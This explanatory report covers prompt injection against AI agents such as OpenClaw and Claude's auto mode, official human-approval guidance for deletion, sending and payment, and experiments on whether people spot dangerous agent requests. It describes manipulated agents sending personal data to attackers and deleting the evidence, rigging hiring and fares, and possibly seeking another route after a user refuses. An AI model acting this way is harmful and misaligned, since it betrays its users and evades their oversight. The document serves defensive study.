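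Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products. But it also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A separate guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, says the model behaves differently with text that users paste into their messages, which may be related.

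Smaller models have improved too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October for quick and repetitive work.

In a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on. Automatic review therefore seems to have made a difference in Anthropic's tests, which Trajectory Labs' test could not detect.

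### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing models because each model faces the same test. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that the model is secure, since a different attack might have worked.

Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the published results, so every model in the comparison faced attacks designed for another model. Gray Swan found in a competition that attacks on weaker models "barely transferred upward" to stronger ones. For example, 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen-3-VL-235B failed on every closed model. Attacks tuned on Opus 4.7 might therefore have failed against Opus 5 even if Opus 5 had serious weaknesses.

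Within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, Johann Rehberger, a specialist in prompt injection, had found an attack on the newer model, Opus 5, in auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the attack works about 80% of the time by Rehberger's own count, and that in a few cases auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code. This is compatible with the zero in Trajectory Labs' test, because that figure is an average over 72 prepared scenarios, while Rehberger measured a single attack he had developed for this target.

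An attacker's success depends on persistence as well as skill. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, no attack succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200 attempts.

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

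1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt and be close to 100% long before the 200th. The measured rate after 200 attempts was lower, which suggests that the model resisted attacks in some scenarios however often the attacker tried, while attacks in other scenarios succeeded quickly. An average success rate hides this difference, which matters because an attacker needs only one scenario where the attack works.

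Attack sets also become less useful for testing as developers learn from them, because a better score could mean only that the model has learned to recognise the old attacks. Gray Swan gives AI companies the successful attacks on their own models to help them train better defences, but it holds back part of the collection for later tests.

Anyone can run the same agent program that users have, so an attacker can test a skill in private, revise it and publish only a version that works in a store. A user who installs that skill faces the attacker's best attempt, so the average attack success rate in a benchmark may greatly understate the risk.

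## What official guidance requires before deletion, sending and payment

Public agencies advise users to require a person's approval before an agent takes its most damaging actions, because models sometimes follow hostile instructions. The lists of actions differ, but deleting, sending and paying appear often. Very little of this advice is binding. The closest to a rule is a Chinese convention on payments, which applies to members of an industry association.

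### Singapore's four actions

The most detailed advice comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Its *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, covers the safe use of OpenClaw and draws on the agency's general framework for AI agents and the experience of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. The recommendations are voluntary, and IMDA describes them as practices that users "can consider adopting".

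IMDA suggests letting an agent do low-risk work unaided and requiring a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It gives four examples:

- financial transactions
- running code in production environments, meaning the live systems that a business depends on
- deleting critical data
- sending external communications on behalf of an organisation

IMDA doesn't define critical data, and its last example, read literally, doesn't cover a private person's email to a friend. The agency is stricter with individuals about money than the list suggests. It advises them not to use the open-source version of OpenClaw for financial transactions at all, so approval before a payment is the fallback for people who do it anyway.

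IMDA also prefers that the surrounding system enforce the pause, so that the delete command can't run until the program has received the user's answer. A user can instead write in OpenClaw's settings that the agent must ask before deleting anything, but the pause then depends on the model following that instruction. IMDA warns that such instructions "are not fail-safe and may be bypassed or 'forgotten'".

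Such a control works only while the program itself is secure. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a flaw in early versions of OpenClaw that let an attacker take full control of it if the user clicked a malicious link. The attacker could presumably then switch off the approval prompts too. IMDA therefore recommends keeping the most important safeguards, such as the emergency stop, network limits and activity logs, in a separate system that the agent can't change.

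Finally, IMDA asks users to test the pause before relying on it. In its example, a tester asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder", and the agent should stop, show a preview and wait for approval before deleting files. This is a good test because the request is vague. The agent may select files the user wants to keep, and a preview can reveal this before they are deleted. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of OpenClaw, under its earlier name Clawdbot, in which the agent passed 58.9% of the tests overall but none of those on misunderstood intentions and unsafe assumptions.

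IMDA adds two harder tests, which check whether the agent still pauses for confirmation partway through a long, multi-step task and what it does after the user refuses. An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle may look for another way to delete the same files.

Two weeks later, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency turned the case study into separate checklists for organisations and individuals in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). The checklist for organisations repeats all four actions. The one for individuals contains only the general advice to identify points that need human approval, "especially for high-stakes and irreversible actions". It does not name deletion, sending or payment, although home users probably need the examples most.

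### China's warnings of March 2026

Chinese agencies issued several warnings within two weeks of each other after OpenClaw, nicknamed "lobster" in China, spread quickly there. Of these, the warning from the industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB) has the clearest rule on confirmation. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) dates it to 11 March. The full text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), lists six things to do and six to avoid, which the NVDB calls suggestions.

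Under the third item, users should grant only the permissions a task needs, and important operations, such as deleting files, sending data or changing system settings, should require a second confirmation or human approval. Combining the two makes sense because approval works best as an addition to narrow access, which reduces the number of actions that need approval.

"Sending data" covers more than Singapore's "external communications". It includes a script that uploads a presentation to an outside server, as the false backup in the 2025 PowerPoint experiment did. A prompt asking for permission to run a script may not reveal the upload, so it helps to send all of the agent's outgoing traffic through a checkpoint that controls which services it may contact, as IMDA advises.

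Singapore's four examples don't include changes to system settings, though IMDA addresses much of the same risk by keeping safeguards beyond the agent's control. Such changes should be on the list because a single one could remove the approval step for everything else.

In separate advice on financial trading, the NVDB recommends human review, a second confirmation for key operations and a circuit breaker, which halts trading when something goes wrong. One risk it cites is an agent that keeps placing orders out of control. For personal assistants, it recommends allowing access only to necessary folders, and either banning high-risk commands or requiring a second confirmation before they run.

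It advises users to be cautious about downloading from ClawHub, to review a skill's code before installing it, and to avoid any skill with instructions to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password. The last rule would have excluded much of the ClawHavoc campaign, which depended on false prerequisites. It would also exclude some legitimate skills with real setup steps, and it would have missed money-radar, which used no malware but steered users towards products that paid its publisher.

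Most users would find it hard to review the code. Zheng and colleagues describe people who don't recognise the risk, don't know the remedy, or know the remedy but can't apply it. Their solution includes a skill, Aegis4All, that checks OpenClaw's settings and guides the user through repairs. This may well help, but it requires the user to trust another skill.

The other warnings focus more on isolation. On 10 March China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand its user and delete emails or essential business data. According to CGTN, a state broadcaster, the team recommended isolated environments, access controls, activity logs and trusted sources for plugins, with automatic updates switched off. CGTN's list does not include an approval step. On 22 March CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published longer guidelines. Individuals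 should run OpenClaw on a dedicated or isolated machine without administrator rights and keep sensitive personal data off it, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026).

Switching off automatic updates gives some protection against a skill that turns harmful later, but it can also delay fixes. IMDA reports that OpenCVE, which tracks software vulnerabilities, had listed more than 400 related to OpenClaw by late April. The NVDB recommends automatic reminders of new versions, which let the user decide whether to update. CNCERT also tells users to install security patches promptly.

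A notice to industrial companies is stricter than the advice to the public. According to Huanqiu, it says that, in principle, they should not give OpenClaw system-level permissions. One reason is that the agent might ignore an operator's legitimate commands and disrupt production. A confirmation prompt would do little to prevent this.

### The six-agency guidance and OWASP

On 1 May, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary generative AI because they can plan and act without human intervention. The agencies want human approval to remain in place for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

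"High-impact" is a broader test than a list of actions because it can cover dangerous changes that nobody thought to list, but each organisation has to work out what it includes. The agencies also want strict limits on agents' privileges. The NSA explains that excessive privileges can increase the damage from a single break-in.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published a list of the ten main risks of agent applications in December 2025, which IMDA used as a reference. Zheng and colleagues cite OWASP's observation that newly installed agents often have exposed management ports and run with elevated privileges. An approval prompt doesn't fix either problem, because an intruder who enters through an open port may not trigger the prompt. IMDA also recommends basing tests of safeguards against indirect prompt injection on OWASP's work, especially when the agent uses outside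 skills.

### Rules for payment companies

Payments are the only area where an official body has gone beyond advising users. On 24 August the Payment and Clearing Association of China released a convention for companies that let agents make payments. The central bank supervises the association, whose members include commercial banks and all the major licensed payment institutions, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026).

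Members have to define what a user has authorised an agent to do, verify the user's identity and intention to make the transaction, and reduce possible losses through measures such as transaction limits. They must also sign agreements with users that set out who is liable. The convention also asks them to develop ways to "know your agent", an extension of the banking rule "know your customer".

Under the Payment & Clearing Association of China's convention on agent payments, a company must notify the association, test the service, and prepare human support, emergency procedures and a way to roll the service back before an agent may start payments by itself (李, 2026). *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (李, 2026) describes the convention as a soft form of self-regulation, so it has more force than a suggestion but less than a law. The convention places no duty on the author of a skill or on the store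 that carries it.

China may introduce binding rules for other uses. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government bodies issued guidelines on agent development on 8 May. According to a translation by Sinocism, the guidelines support mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. In other fields, the government encourages companies to follow the relevant standards.

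| Issuer | Date in 2026 | What should wait for a person | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVDB, China | 11 March | Deleting files, sending data, changing system settings; key operations in trading | Suggestions |
| Six agencies, five countries | 1 May | High-impact actions | Guidance |
| IMDA, Singapore | 14 May | Financial transactions, running code in production, deleting critical data, sending external communications | Voluntary |
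| Payment and Clearing Association of China | 24 August | Payments, through checks on the user's identity and intention | Self-regulation for members |

### Why deletion, sending and payment recur

The Singaporean agencies give high stakes and irreversibility as the main reasons for their choice. Deletion, sending and payment fit that description in slightly different ways, and it helps to consider whether anyone can undo the action, whether it reaches other people, and how fast the harm occurs.

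Deleted files can often be recovered from a recycle bin or a backup, but without either the loss may be permanent. An agent can also empty a folder or an inbox before its user notices. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), an entry in an incident database, records that OpenClaw unintentionally deleted users' emails and hard drive data. This kind of harm can happen without an attacker, and the agent would have a fair chance of preventing it by accurately describing the deletion and asking the user to confirm.

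A sent message is harder to take back. The sender can ask the recipient to delete it, but can't make them forget a password or a medical result. The message also carries the user's name, so the recipient may act on it as if the user had written it. If the message sends stolen data to an attacker, a correction is useless.

Payments vary most in how easily they can be reversed. A bank may reverse a card payment, while a cryptocurrency transfer usually can't be recovered unless the recipient agrees. The recipient may move the money on at once, and an agent can repeat the same mistake many times in a few minutes. Transaction limits cap the loss even when nobody notices the first bad payment.

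None of this means that an agent should ask before every deletion, message or payment. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *d* the chance that the person notices, *L* the loss that nobody can reverse afterwards, and *c* the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one email in 1,000 is wrong, the user would catch half of the wrong ones, and each interruption costs 10 cents' worth of attention. Asking is then worthwhile only if a wrong email does more than $200 of damage. That would justify asking before sending a contract to a client, but probably not before sending the user a reminder. The probability of a wrong action, *p*, is far higher for a malicious skill, but the program does not identify which skills are malicious.

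The numbers are invented, but the formula shows why the official lists are short. Each extra prompt adds to the total burden on users, and approval fatigue may lower *d* for the important prompts. Confirmation also isn't the only remedy, since a backup lowers *L* for deletion without interrupting anyone.

### Actions that don't fit the list

Overwriting a file can destroy its content just as deletion can. If the agent replaces last year's accounts with a summary and keeps no earlier version, the accounts are gone. Moving a file to the recycle bin looks like deletion but is very easy to undo. A sensible program would therefore decide whether to ask for confirmation based on the action's effect on the data. It could save the old version and continue, and ask the user only when it can't save one.

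Sharing a folder lets other people read its contents and often any files the user adds later. Withdrawing access stops further reading but doesn't recover copies already made. Sharing therefore belongs with sending, even though nothing is sent at the time and the harm may come weeks later. A useful confirmation prompt would list the people who gain access and state that future files are included.

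A recurring payment turns one approval into many transactions. A user who agrees to $15 a month may see only that figure and not the yearly cost of $180. Wang Pengbo, a financial analyst quoted by Yicai Global, divides the development of agent payments into three steps. The agent first assists with payments, then starts them under preset conditions, and finally starts them under general conditions. Wang says that most current services only assist with transactions. A subscription fits the second step, where the user's approval is meaningful if it covers the payee, the amount, the interval and an end date or total limit, and if any change to these requires a new approval. Under the third step, the user might approve little more than a goal, such as keeping the kitchen stocked, and would have to rely mainly on spending limits for protection.

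A draft normally waits for a person to press send, but it can go out without that step if the agent can schedule it, or if another program automatically sends whatever appears in a certain folder. In those cases, the user should approve the step that triggers sending, such as scheduling the draft or saving it to that folder. The approval should also apply to a specific text and list of recipients. Otherwise the agent could add a recipient after the user has read the draft.

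Calendar entries raise a similar problem. On many calendar services, adding a guest to an event sends that person an invitation, which can contain any text. An agent without email access could still pass on private information this way, and a rule that mentions only email would not cover this.

### Confirmation in an email product

The security guide from Nylas, a company that connects software to email and calendar accounts, shows how developers can put these recommendations into practice. It recommends treating all email and calendar content as untrusted and requiring explicit confirmation before any operation that sends, deletes or modifies something. Because the rule applies to modification, it also covers overwriting, which Singapore's list doesn't include.

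Nylas's MCP server splits sending a message into two tool calls. The agent first calls a tool that asks for confirmation, then a second tool that sends the message. Nylas says this sequence exists specifically to protect against prompt injection. The program running the agent can pause between the calls and wait for the user, but if it doesn't, an agent under an attacker's influence could make both calls itself. The user's answer must come from outside the model for this design to be the kind of control that IMDA recommends.

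Nylas also has a command-line tool, and the sample command in its guide for logging outgoing mail includes an option that appears to confirm the message in advance. This is convenient for a developer whose program sends routine notices, but it would let an agent that writes its own commands decide whether to send the message.

Permissions offer firmer protection, and the guide matches them to the job:

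| What the agent does | What Nylas recommends |
|---|---|
| Summarises an inbox | Read email, with no sending or deleting |
| Schedules meetings | Read the calendar and create events, with no access to email |
| Drafts replies | Create drafts only; the user sends them |
| Works as a full assistant | Read and write email and calendar, with confirmation before sending |

An agent that only summarises an inbox needs no confirmation before sending, because it can't send. Only the full assistant depends on confirmation, and it also has the most capabilities that could be misused. Nylas tells developers to enforce these limits through the permissions attached to the agent's credentials and to treat written rules in the system prompt as an additional layer, which is close to Singapore's advice. The limits are only as good as the permission categories, though. The scheduling agent, for example, could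 still contact outsiders through invitations.

The company also recommends logging, especially for messages sent and items deleted. It keeps records of permitted and refused requests for 400 days when developers use its newer type of access key. A log can't recall a sent message, but it can help a user find out which messages went out and warn the recipients.

### Tying an approval to one payment

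A payment service can make an approval more exact than an email tool usually does, because a payment has few parts. The user can approve a payee, amount, currency and purpose, and the service can refuse a transaction that differs in any of them. To make this enforceable, the user's device can digitally sign those details. If the agent or a skill later changes the amount or payee, the signature no longer matches.

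This would stop a skill from showing the user one purchase and making another. It wouldn't have protected people who joined letssendit's token scheme, where the payee and amount in the request could have been correct. The Chinese convention's check on the user's intention has the same limit, since a deceived user still intends to pay.

The convention also gives association members the primary responsibility for the security of users' accounts, transactions and funds, a senior official told Yicai Global, and only licensed institutions may run the core parts of a payment. Such a company has more to lose from a carelessly designed approval screen than the anonymous publisher of a skill does. If a user approves a payment that a malicious skill proposed, the liability agreements that members must sign with their users will largely determine who bears the loss.

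## Experiments on whether people catch a dangerous request

Asking for approval prevents harm only when the person recognises a dangerous request and refuses it. Two experiments published in 2026 tested how often people recognise danger. In one, professional testers refused about one in seven clearly dangerous commands. In the other, people working with agents that an attacker had manipulated noticed something wrong about 14% of the time.

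### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and published the results in August. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text was different, so approving it did no damage.

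The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic review, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The published counts are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

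If a person and auto mode had both checked every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%). The person would have added little more than half a percentage point to what auto mode stopped alone. People caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Someone who had to approve only a few kinds of action, such as payments, might read each request more closely and catch more of what auto mode misses.

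Claude Code users refuse only about 3% of permission prompts in everyday use. The testers seemed more likely to refuse when a command was clearly dangerous, but the increase was far too small.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach a 50th prompt, which would exaggerate the effect. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so earlier prompts explain only a small part of the problem.

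### Habituation to warnings

People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Much of the evidence that this affects computer security comes from older research on browser and phone warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) reports brain scans in which activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time a security warning appeared. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which people heeded permission warnings much less by the end, though the drop was smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

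*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found a similar pattern in real browsing data covering more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. These included certificate warnings, which appear when a website can't properly prove its identity. Chrome users continued past 81.8% of warnings about the most common certificate error, compared with 57.4% for a rarer one, and they dismissed the common one faster.

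The same study found that people heed most malware and phishing warnings. Users of the standard versions of the two browsers continued past only 7% to 23% of them. A likely reason is that a browser shows these warnings only when a site is on a list of dangerous sites, and the list is almost always right. An agent's permission prompt usually appears before an ordinary action, so users learn that approving it is normally harmless.

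Approval at installation also did poorly, but because few people read or understood what they were approving. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the screen that appeared before a user installed a phone app and listed everything the app could access. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of those in an online survey correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Someone installing a skill has a harder job, because a skill doesn't have to provide such a list.

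Some evidence now suggests that people habituate to AI agents too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. They also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

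Some of this trust may have been justified. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. Reviewing finished code also takes far longer than approving a command, so the percentages don't apply to permission prompts.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage goes beyond boredom with prompts because long use of AI systems weakens the attention and skills people need to supervise them. Their position paper draws on research from many fields but doesn't test approval prompts.

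### Nothing at stake for the testers

In Anthropic's experiment, a dangerous command couldn't have harmed the testers' own files, money or employer. The testers may have approved it because they felt safe, or because they were being paid to finish a task.

Older laboratory studies had the same weakness. Akhawe and Felt describe one by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues in which more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue past a warning. In another, by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants continued past a certificate warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did.

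The second result gives a rough idea of how much real stakes could matter. If real stakes reduced approvals in Anthropic's experiment by the same proportion, about a third, people would still approve nearly 60% of the dangerous commands. A bank login differs from a coding session in many ways, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the lack of real stakes can't explain most of the failures.

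Other features of the experiment probably made the dangerous requests easier to catch than they would be in a real attack. The commands were clearly dangerous, and they replaced a prompt that was part of the tester's work. A malicious skill can make its request look like the next step of the job, as the false prerequisites in the ClawHavoc campaign did.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results also can't show whether everyone had a similar chance of catching it or whether a few careful people would have caught nearly all such commands. The difference matters to a company choosing who should approve an agent's actions. Testers also had no chance to become more careful after a first alarm.

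Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The research vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which is some protection against bias. But the announcement doesn't give the number of different commands in the test, or how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode each refused. Those refusals matter because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless.

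The low human score is more credible than auto mode's high score. The dangers were chosen to be obvious, which should have helped the testers too, but they still missed most of them. Auto mode caught 89%, but it may do much worse on less obvious dangers. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed far more than Anthropic had reported for ordinary use. Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant approval requests, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

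### HAT-Lab's manipulated agents

The other experiment, published in February, tested whether people notice that an agent is working against them. For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a test platform with nine realistic tasks. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent users of AI and 39% of them in IT or other technical jobs. Each person completed three tasks in a session of about 40 minutes, and every task included an attack.

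In a hiring task, hidden text in a résumé led the agent to favour that candidate. In an email task, an incoming message made the agent send personal information to the attacker and then delete the evidence. In a travel task, which came closest to a malicious skill, an altered description of a ride-booking tool made the agent add $10 to a competitor's fare.

The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's work. They generously counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants counted as identifying the attack only if they also described correctly how it worked. These questions measured awareness, and participants didn't have to approve or refuse the harmful step. Some may have had doubts that they forgot or didn't report.

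Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning about the agent:

| Warning | All participants who noticed | Technical experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| An alert that interrupted the work | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

In the group with the single notice, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. These are the paper's two best-known figures, but the abstract reports the 8.6% without stating that it covers only the group with the weakest warning. Across all three groups, 14.1% noticed something.

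These percentages also seem to be shares of tasks, although the paper describes them as shares of participants. Elsewhere it reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack. That is about twice 14.1%, which makes sense if each person had three chances to notice one. The group sizes are also inconsistent, with about 100 people per warning in the text but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables. These problems make the exact figures less reliable, but participants missed most of the attacks however the figures are interpreted.

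If everyone had had the same 14.1% chance of noticing an attack in each of three tasks, about 37% would have noticed at least one. Only 28% did, which suggests that some people noticed more than once and may be much better at this than others. Anthropic's test couldn't show such differences because each tester got only one command.

### Why experts sometimes did worse

Technical experts noticed fewer attacks than other participants did with each of the three warnings. The difference was largest in a coding task where the agent recommended a malicious software package. None of the experts noticed the attack, compared with 8.1% of the others. In a task about judging a job candidate's code, 9.1% of the experts and 13.5% of the others noticed it.

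Li, Dai and colleagues attribute this to experts using their knowledge to judge whether the result was good, and assuming that an agent producing good work was also working honestly. Other participants were also absorbed in their tasks but had less reason to feel sure of the agent's competence. One IT professional said they had missed the alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems".

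This is plausible but not well established. The overall gaps are only three or four percentage points, and the two groups with stronger warnings included 29 and 21 experts, so chance could explain the differences. The tasks that needed special knowledge also went to people with relevant backgrounds, so the experts may have faced harder attacks on average.

Akhawe and Felt found a similar pattern with some browser warnings but not others. Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more technical than average, continued past 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. A skilled user may sometimes have a good reason to continue, but neither study supports relying on technical knowledge as a protection.

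About three-quarters of HAT-Lab's participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but the more confident ones noticed no more attacks than the rest. People rated the attack in a medical task as the most serious, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. Li, Dai and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowing about a risk and acting on it. However, the sample questionnaire told people about the manipulation before asking how serious it was, so the ratings don't show that they had the danger in mind while they worked. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, provides better evidence of such a gap. It found that developers who knew of incidents involving agents were no more careful when approving actions.

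### Which warnings helped

The single notice had little effect, and only 24% of the people who received it remembered seeing it. The reminder beside each answer and the interrupting alert were both much more effective, but people still missed three-quarters of the attacks even with the alert.

The alert worked best when the problem was easy to check. It raised the share of people who noticed the problem from 6.3% to 40% in a task about cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task. The share rose only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task and from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task, where participants had to look up the real price elsewhere to spot the false fare. A prompt that makes people stop is therefore not enough if they can't easily check whether the request is safe.

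The alert also had the advantage of appearing when the agent's output was suspicious, in an experiment where the researchers had planned the attacks. Few real products could match this, because they would first have to detect the suspicious output. A product that could do so reliably could often block the action without asking the user.

People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing the stronger warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A company that adds approval prompts could make its users feel safer without making them much better at catching an attack.

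### A rare danger among many harmless requests

Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 harmless ones. Most users will encounter real attacks far less often, which probably makes the attacks even harder to catch.

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Hacking The Human* tested this with an email task in which attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of 300 messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. So when an automated scanner removes more of the attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain.

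*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports on a browser game in which players made 409,000 decisions to approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. Players knew that some commands would be threats, and about 34% were. They missed about a third of all threats but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. By comparison, Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of clearly dangerous commands.

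The game used different commands and different people, so rarity isn't the only possible reason for that gap. Some players also caught every threat but blocked many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% of players did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. At work, someone who blocked more than that would soon stop using the agent or switch the prompts off.

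If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the user would see a dangerous request about once every 200 days. If they performed like Anthropic's testers, they would approve it about 86% of the time, or 95% if it came late in a long session. They might do worse after months of harmless prompts, though real stakes could make them more careful.

This also changes when asking is worthwhile. In the earlier email example, where the user caught half the mistakes, asking made sense if a wrong email did more than $200 of damage. The damage would have to exceed about $735 if the user caught only 13.6% of mistakes, and $2,000 if the user caught 5%. A large payment or the deletion of irreplaceable files would still justify a prompt, but most routine commands wouldn't.

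A company that depends on human approval can measure how well its own staff catch dangerous requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes occasionally giving reviewers a harmless but clearly wrong request and blocking it before it takes effect if they approve it. This resembles Anthropic's experiment but uses people's real work, so there would be much less doubt about the stakes. It would also make suspicious requests more common, which might keep reviewers more alert. However, there is little evidence of a lasting benefit. In HAT-Lab, more than 90% of the people who noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers didn't test whether they were.

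## Experiments with other ways of asking for approval

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A malicious instruction in one of the documents, a vendor's note, leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved this auditor, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is unremarkable. But if the user approves the request, the auditor receives the raw invoice rows, which the user wanted to withhold.

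*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish local violations from cumulative ones. A local violation is visible in the request itself, such as a transfer to a recipient the user has banned. A cumulative violation is visible only when someone connects the request with earlier steps. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they could have seen the danger by reading the commands. A careful user could read the invoice request several times and still approve it, because the prompt doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

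### Four versions of an approval prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen:

- The conventional prompt had a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact inputs, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log added the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent had done, in order.
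- The consequence screen had the same facts as the log, but arranged them around a statement of what the action would do.

For the invoice email, the reviewer saw a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending the email would transfer it to the approved auditor. The statement didn't label this a violation. The screen quoted the user's instruction word for word, and the reviewer had to notice that the two conflicted. The reviewer could also check the statement by opening the recorded events behind it.

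Each person judged 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. That gave 960 decisions, 240 for each screen.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
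| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of rearranging that information is much less certain. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence screen. After adjustment for task type and length, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The interval includes zero, so a larger study could find that the consequence statement adds nothing to a good log. The statement did seem to save about five seconds per decision.

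The consequence screen did no better than the log in the most complicated cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and suggest a small diagram instead.

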